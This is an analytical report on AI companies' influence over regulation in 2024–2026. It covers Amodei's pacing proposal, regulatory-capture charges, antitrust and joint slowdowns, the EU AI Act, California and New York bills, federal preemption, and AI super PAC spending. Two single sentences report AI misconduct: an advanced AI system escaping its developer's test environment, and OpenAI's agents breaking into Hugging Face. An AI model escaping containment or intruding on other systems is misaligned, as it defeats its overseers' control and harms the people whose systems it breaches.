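- A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
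- The government could block risky training.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable while authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

Under the proposal, a developer could presumably sell its new model while it waited to use it for research, so the main drawback would be a delay to the next model. If a developer produced two much stronger models a year, the waits would total 120 to 180 days, although staff and older models could keep working on the next model during the waits.

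### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is the best-known critic of these requests. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that, after Amodei's September essay, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to the risks, was "orchestrated". According to Axios, he called the November plan regulatory capture too.

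Sacks claims that the companies exaggerate the danger and that the rules they want would protect them from competitors. These claims need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, a company can sincerely fear its technology and still prefer the version of a law that suits it best.

Several commentators outside the administration share some of Sacks's suspicion. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to "cement their market position" and block newcomers. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word because the large companies wrote the proposals themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but objects to letting Amodei set the terms while his company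 is winning the race.

Anthropic replied partly through Amodei's 2025 defense of California's SB 53, in which he pointed out that the bill's main duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that start-ups were important customers, so Anthropic had no reason to harm them. In the November essay he wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that good safety practices at one company pressed others to match them.

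However, Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from heavier burdens. The rules could indirectly hurt a small company that builds on Claude if they led Anthropic to raise its prices or delay a model. The small company's large customers might also demand the same safety reports the law requires of bigger companies. A fast-growing developer must prepare for the rules before it reaches the threshold.

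### Who would bear the cost

The companies' main proposals would burden different developers.

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Effect on small developers | What the company did without a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's licences, 2023 | Developers of the most capable models | Altman wanted to spare them | OpenAI tested its own models |
| Developer's blueprint, June 2026 | Large developers, many already under state laws | State laws exempt many of them | Much of the work was already compulsory |
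| Anthropic's leaked draft, October 2026 | Developers whose models could cause mass harm | Probably few affected at first | Little, since the draft mostly defined the government's powers |
| Amodei's pacing law, November 2026 | Developers of the strongest models, mainly in lost time | Little direct effect while their models are weaker | Anthropic admitted outside evaluators and delayed a training run |

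The June blueprint fits the theory of raising rivals' costs fairly well. A company that already complies with California's and New York's laws would pay little more under a federal law that copied them, and preemption would protect it from new state requirements. But its largest rivals already comply too, so it would gain little advantage over them. The blueprint would more likely protect the large developers as a group, by reducing the rules they face rather than by keeping newcomers out.

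Anthropic's leaked draft seems meant to protect the company more from the government than from competitors. A law with high damage thresholds and one responsible agency would make it harder for the government to issue another order like the one in June. Google and OpenAI would benefit in the same way. This explanation fits the anger of the safety advocates, who thought the thresholds would make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

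The pacing law is the hardest of the four to explain as regulatory capture. Its largest burden would be lost time, which would fall on the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic was one of them. If Anthropic were six months ahead of a smaller competitor and had to wait an extra four months a year, a competitor whose models were too weak to trigger the waits could catch up in about 18 months without improving any faster than before.

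The law would help Anthropic more if it applied to every serious challenger. The current leaders would then keep their positions while each spent less on the race, and a company that has just reached the front would lose its chance to overtake them. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay, according to Karpf. Their approval weakens the claim that the plan would mainly hurt Anthropic's closest rivals, but it fits a plan that suits all the current leaders.

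The outcome would depend on details such as how the law defined a much stronger model and whether it applied to foreign developers that sell in the United States. Amodei presented his November plan as an early outline, so those details were still open. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### The cost Anthropic accepted alone

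A reasonable answer to Sacks's question about permission is that a developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others, while the industry as a whole barely slows. But a company that believes its own warnings should be willing to accept some losses without waiting for its rivals, as Anthropic did in November.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, would now start in January, after more work on security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model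 for research on making AI more capable. Lotz's (2026) headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, put the delay before the proposed law.

Losing six weeks matters in a close race. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch's index, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points, a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. OpenAI matched that model within days, which suggests that Anthropic has little time to spare.

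The net cost of the delay could be smaller, because Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could use the chips reserved for training to serve customers or run smaller experiments. A reputation for caution also helps the company commercially. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that Anthropic asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He sees a similar effect with customers. These benefits offset some of what Anthropic gives up by delaying, though they don't make the delay insincere.

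The delay did little to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That supports Amodei's argument that one company cannot control the industry's pace alone. It also makes the announcement better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make a sacrifice than of any safety benefit.

People who are more worried than Amodei consider his plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls it a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he thinks this would probably also require an international agreement. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement.

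A pause would cost Anthropic much more than the waits it proposes, because the company needs fast-growing sales to pay for the computing it has ordered. Its refusal to support a pause may therefore reflect its financial interests, although Amodei's stated reason, that China might get ahead, could be entirely sincere.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

The case for a joint slowdown resembles the case for a cartel. Suppose three developers each plan a $10 billion training run. If only one postpones its run, it saves $10 billion but loses $15 billion in sales to the other two, so none wants to go first. If all three postpone, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers. Someone worried about safety would see this as a way out of a dangerous race, while an antitrust lawyer would see three competitors agreeing to give customers a worse product than competition would have produced.

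Chatbot subscribers made the second argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported.

In 1961, in a dispute between railways and truckers, the Supreme Court held that US antitrust law allows companies to campaign together for a law, even if they want it to hurt their competitors. The developers' calls for Congress to act should therefore be fairly safe from antitrust claims. A private agreement to slow down before any law existed would not have the same protection.

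The subscribers will also need evidence that the companies agreed to something. Similar public statements alone are not enough, because competitors can hold the same opinion independently. The companies also don't appear to have slowed down in the following weeks, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models between late October and mid-November. Private messages between executives would be much more useful, if they exist. Anthropic's training delay is probably weak evidence of an agreement, because a company may slow its own work without consulting anyone.

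Amodei wrote in his September essay that some forms of coordination would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, because sharing safety test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next model.

The request drew criticism on the right. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece in The Patriot Post, demanded that the companies stop pretending antitrust law must give way "so you can form a cartel". The headline of Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, indicates that antitrust had also become a lobbying subject by the third quarter.

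Anthropic had raised the issue well before the subscribers sued. In 2024 it asked regulators for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows, according to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Felstead thinks fear of an investigation can discourage useful cooperation even when it is legal. He compares several kinds, including testing jointly, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The main antitrust risks he examines are limits on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive commercial information. A joint pause directly raises the risk of limits on output, while a shared accident report need not raise any of these risks if it leaves out prices and product plans.

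Felstead suggests either new legislation, modelled on existing US laws that protect some joint research and information sharing, or clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance is quicker to issue and harder for companies to abuse, since an agency can withdraw it. But only a law passed by Congress could stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

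## Whether company pressure changed AI laws

When a company asks for a change to a bill and gets it, the company may have persuaded the legislators, or they may have been planning the change anyway. To tell which happened, researchers can check when the company made the request, compare the bill's text before and after it, and look for other possible causes, such as other groups that wanted the same change, an accident, an election, or the officials' own reasons for making it.

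A list of requests that legislators granted is weak evidence of a company's influence unless other causes have been considered. If legislators usually drop half of the disputed clauses in a bill before passing it, a company that objects to ten clauses will see about five disappear even if its objections had no effect. Cases where large developers ask for opposite things are more informative, because the result can't be attributed to pressure from the industry as a whole.

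This method misses some influence. Companies talk to legislators' staff in private, and a legislator who expects opposition to a clause may leave it out of the first draft.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use and put strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. It had no special duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. In 2022, EU legislators considered amendments that would have treated these models as high-risk regardless of their use.

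For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain records of what OpenAI asked for. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and the company sent officials a seven-page paper that September. The table compares OpenAI's main requests with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Result |
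|---|---|
| Don't class general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Granted, but the Act puts separate duties on these models |
| Drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its output could pass as human work | Granted |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Largely granted, through an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks |
| Allow quick safety updates without a new official assessment | Little change from the 2021 draft, which already exempted some planned updates |

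OpenAI did well on this list, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models. The records therefore show that large developers got much of what they wanted, but not that OpenAI's paper was the reason.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text with new duties for "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported this separate category. So the company avoided the strictest duties proposed in 2022 but ended up with more duties than the Commission had first planned in its 2021 draft.

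Negotiations between Parliament and the EU's governments continued until December 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had pressed for lighter rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, wanted binding duties, arguing that the burden would otherwise shift to companies that build products on other developers' models. The Act keeps the binding duties but exempts freely licensed models from some of them.

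Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Fines can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

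In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the EU's AI Act. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect that August, though the Commission could not impose fines for another year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

In November 2025, the Commission changed course and proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for most of these uses would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery would move from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. Company pressure was one likely cause, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, and the US government was pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules. The proposal mainly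 helps companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring. It does less for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose duties as model developers had already begun.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on vital infrastructure.

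In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency for advanced models and stopped the state from penalising developers for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. In August, legislators dropped the agency and limited penalties mostly to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it. The changes closely match Anthropic's requests, and Wiener publicly credited the company's input, so this is unusually good evidence of one company's influence.

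OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, but Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it. OpenAI argued that Congress rather than the states should regulate the dangers of advanced AI. The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

Newsom gave a different reason from OpenAI's in his veto message, objecting that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones used in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous. That can't be the whole explanation, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also concentrates on the largest developers. Opposition from companies and investors may have mattered more than he said. But SB 1047's opponents also included Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress, and some AI researchers.

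| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models that cost over $100 million in computing | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care against disasters | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down fully | Yes | No |
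| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of computing used in training | $1 million |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

The largest fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train. The veto also delayed regulation by about a year, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta therefore gained a good deal from the veto, even though California still ended up regulating them.

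Part of the difference between the bills came from Newsom's own advisers. After the veto he asked a group of researchers for advice, and in their June 2025 report they favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent checks on companies' claims. Wiener's bill followed much of this advice and for a time included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed these in September. Industry opposition is a likely cause, since the researchers had not called for removing the audits.

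Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement came too late to shape most of the text, but it made it harder for other developers to argue that no leading company could accept the law. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, opposed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the US government. It got only a small part of this, a clause that lets the state accept a suitable federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting requirement. Meta called the signed law a positive step.

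### New York's RAISE Act

State assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act. Bores later became a target of election advertising funded by the AI industry when he ran for Congress. The New York legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign it. New York governors can use this time to negotiate changes, which the legislature later passes as a separate amendment.

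| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of disaster | Banned | Not banned |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
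| New state office for advanced AI | No | Yes |

The ban on dangerous releases was the bill's strongest limit on growth, since it could have kept a finished model off the market. Without it, the law mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents.

Technology trade groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had opposed the bill. Anthropic took no position on it in June, but Jack Clark, one of its founders, complained that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The cut in fines met that objection. Clark had said he was worried about small companies, but the bill covered only developers that spent heavily on training. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final law while asking for a federal one.

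Hochul had first proposed replacing almost the whole bill with California's wording. Matching California's law was itself a reason for the cuts, because two similar laws are easier to follow and enforce. President Trump had also ordered federal action against state AI laws that month, which gave Hochul another reason to avoid a stricter one. Companies clearly wanted the cuts, but Hochul wanted them too, and she could have vetoed the whole bill.

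Despite their losses, Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gained an office in New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

### The fight over federal preemption

Companies that had softened state laws also tried to get Congress to override them. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. That March, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration for relief from state laws. Anthropic opposed the ban, and Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that it was too blunt for such a fast-changing technology.

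On 1 July 2025, the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic got the result it wanted, but the margin suggests that the ban would have been removed without the company's involvement. Republican governors, attorneys general from both parties and child-safety groups had all opposed it. Senators were also already writing their own safety rules, and Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) described some of them that October.

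Supporters of preemption failed again in December, when they tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order also called for draft legislation to override conflicting state laws, except those that protect children, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). This was a partial win for companies that wanted preemption, but a president cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

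The next attempt to preempt state AI laws offered federal duties for developers in exchange. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

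The draft took its revenue threshold from SB 53, along with its definition of catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also resembled the blueprint, apparently from OpenAI, that appeared the same month, but this is weak evidence that the blueprint influenced it, because both could have copied the state laws independently.

Safety campaigners opposed the preemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state, and its president told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) found Democrats split between compromise and much stricter rules.

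Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's main rules for advanced models. *What They're Saying*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, reports that they had narrowed the preemption and tightened the auditing and reporting rules. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) explains that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Developers would also have to report serious incidents to a new senior official in the Commerce Department.

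These changes matched the campaigners' requests more closely than those of companies that wanted broad preemption. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, quotes Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, crediting researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft. None of the supporters quoted in the later release was an AI developer. Events also helped the campaigners. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week.

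The revised bill still benefits companies by keeping a single national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk, and by sparing smaller developers the heaviest duties. AVERI, a research group that supports the bill, warned that it might override state laws before their federal replacements were ready. During such a gap, developers would face fewer rules than they do now.

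On 15 September, OpenAI endorsed the requirement for independent audits. It was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The endorsement came eight weeks after the bill was introduced, so it cannot explain why the bill included the audits. It also came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when opposing outside checks would have been hard to defend.

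In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe release, subject to appeal in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Cruz had written the Senate version of the failed 2025 ban on such laws, which would have placed no comparable duties on developers.

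Semafor reported that leading developers and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff comments on the bill while its text was still secret. A company could win a favourable definition at that stage without the change showing in any published draft, so the before-and-after method works worst there.

Congress had passed none of these proposals when voters gave Democrats control of both chambers in November. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will expire, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

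### What Democrats can do with their majorities

Democratic lawmakers plan bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm and the effect of data centres on electricity prices, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The two contenders to lead the Senate are also competing for the support of colleagues who care about AI. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator John Hickenlooper asked both to have an AI plan ready on their first day and suggested that Congress consider banning AI systems that improve themselves. One contender, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026).

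Passing such bills will be hard while Trump, who has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules, can veto them. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 of the Senate's 100 seats. Even with 56, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 to override a veto. They could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. They can also order executives to testify without passing a bill, so scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic is likely to increase before the companies face any new legal duties.

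### Blocking is easier than winning

The companies' main requests were of two kinds. Some aimed to stop or soften a rule, and others aimed to get a new law.

| Request | Companies for it | Companies that wanted something else | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep general-purpose models out of the EU's high-risk class | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Smaller companies that wanted model developers to carry duties | Granted, with separate duties |
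| Replace binding EU duties with codes of conduct | Mistral, Aleph Alpha | The same smaller companies | Refused |
| Veto SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Musk, and Anthropic more cautiously | Granted |
| Pass SB 53 | Anthropic | Trade groups | Granted |
| Block or soften the RAISE Act | Trade groups, Andreessen Horowitz | No leading developer campaigned for the stricter version | Softened |
| Ban state AI laws for ten years | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta | Anthropic | Refused, 99 to 1 |
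| Replace state laws with a federal standard | OpenAI and others | Anthropic, which wanted narrower preemption | Not passed |

Companies got all or part of what they wanted in three of the four attempts to stop or soften a rule, but in only one of the three attempts to get a new law. The one law they got, SB 53, was much weaker than the bill before it and had the support of the governor's advisers. These cases support the view that companies are better at weakening and delaying laws than at getting the ones they want. But seven attempts are too few for a reliable success rate, and these became well known partly because people fought over them.

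Much of the difference comes from how laws pass. If a bill must get through five stages, such as committees, floor votes and a signature, and has an 80% chance at each, it has only a 33% chance of becoming law, because opponents can stop it at any stage. Campaigners have the same advantage when they defend existing law, as they did in July 2025.

Public attention also mattered. The companies suffered their worst defeat over whether states may regulate AI at all, a question that governors and parents' groups could easily understand. They did better on the size of fines and the definition of high risk, much as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts. SB 1047 fits the theory less well, because it was the most heavily reported state AI bill of its year and the companies still got the veto they wanted.

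Blocking bills may help the leading developers less from now on. Before 2025, a stalled bill usually left them without specific safety rules. California's law is now in force and New York's takes effect in January, so if Congress does nothing, the developers must obey both, and other states can add more.

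## Election spending by AI companies and its results

In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies' executives, staff and investors tried to elect a Congress more likely to pass the laws they wanted. They did so mostly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That amount equals about ten hours of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate.

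### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws. One arm, Think Big, spends on Democratic races, and another, American Mission, spends on Republican ones. A third, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centres in October 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, shows that the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million.

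The network itself claims much more. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be pledges, or money held by its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. It also has a Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. The network had spent $23.3 million on 14 races by October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Much of its money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

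Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in two gifts, according to Transformer, a publication on AI politics. That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had barred the use of the first $20 million "to influence federal elections". The company disclosed the condition only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors, so it may have been a legal precaution. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), written after the second gift, describes the condition as applying to Anthropic's donations generally.

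The condition on Anthropic's donation matters less than it seems to, because the money can pay for public education that other donors would otherwise have had to fund. The donation may also raise the legal limit on the nonprofit's election spending. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring such a group to keep political activity below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

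Dario Amodei's personal gift had no such restriction. In May he gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and he and five colleagues together gave it about $3.2 million.

Neither network fully discloses its finances to voters. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action, whose donors are mostly secret (Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calls this ironic for a group that campaigns for openness at AI companies. Leading the Future names its main donors but discloses less about where the money goes. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint, still unproven, alleging that Think Big and American Mission each reported paying nearly all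 their money to a single new company, which hid the final recipients.

Meta concentrated on the states, where most AI laws have passed. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $45 million for Meta's national committee, which has separate arms for Texas and Illinois, and $20 million for its California committee. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta shares another committee with Google. By August, more than $20 million had gone into state races, mostly from those two companies, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The $79 million total excludes this money because it covers only Congress.

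### The cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies, and shares a strategist with it. Sledge describes the method as raising a huge sum and spending it to punish candidates who want stricter rules and to support friendly candidates in both parties.

Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, and the group claimed credit when he lost in 2024. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that being against crypto was "a good way to end your career". In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar.

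Unseating one senator changes only one vote in a hundred, but the same spending may influence many more if the other 99 senators conclude that they could be next. This requires lawmakers to believe that the group caused the defeat. The evidence for that was weak in Brown's case, since he lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11. Trump's support for cryptocurrency also helps explain the 2025 law.

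In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, AI and cryptocurrency groups ran advertisements that rarely mentioned either technology, and the candidates those groups backed often lost (Fortune, 2026).

### The race for New York's 12th District

The networks spent the most on the Democratic primary for a safely Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked one of the candidates, Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First supported him.

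Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million. Transformer later reported $15.0 million for Bores and, on its *Think Big* page, $8.2 million against him, a total of $23.2 million. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives a higher figure of $19 million for Bores, apparently because the article includes other groups that favour AI safety.

On 23 June Bores came second to Micah Lasher, a colleague in the state assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

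Leading the Future opposed Bores, who lost, but it is doubtful that its advertisements caused his defeat. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had put $10 million behind him. AI groups also spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. If each dollar had the same effect, their spending helped him overall. Attack ads may be more effective per dollar than supportive ones, but a single race is not enough evidence to establish this.

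The result also did little for Leading the Future's aims, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. The network did keep the lawmaker who knew most about the subject out of Congress, which could matter if Lasher turns to other issues. Public First lost the race on which it had spent the most all year. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

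### The November results for AI groups alone

The most quoted total for the midterms is $250 million, which combines $79 million from AI groups with $170 million from cryptocurrency groups. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But cryptocurrency groups spent about $64 million of the losing amount in Ohio, where Brown returned to the Senate, so the combined figures are weak evidence about AI groups.

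The table shows the competitive races on White's list in which AI groups spent money on the general election. The South Carolina figure comes from the Leading the Future tracker and includes some money for a primary runoff.

| Race | AI group | Spending | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $5.2 million | Elect Darline Graham (R) | Failed |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1.0 million | Elect Mike Rogers (R) | Failed |
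| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.81 million | Re-elect Susan Collins (R) | Failed |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.17 million | Elect Ashley Hinson (R) | Failed |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.08 million | Re-elect Roger Marshall (R) | Failed |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance | $0.61 million | Defeat Laurie Buckhout (R) | Succeeded |
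| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $0.60 million | Defeat Gabe Evans (R) | Succeeded |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group, and Guardrails Alliance represents tech workers and activists who want stronger rules. Across the seven races, AI groups spent about $7.3 million on unsuccessful efforts and $1.2 million on successful ones. Every Republican in the table lost, so the results follow party more closely than AI policy. Public First had also helped two Republicans in primaries for seats that became competitive in November: Pete Ricketts, who kept his Senate seat in Nebraska, and Rhett Marques, who lost a House race in Alabama.

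*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups won every race in safe seats. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into such races. Five days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

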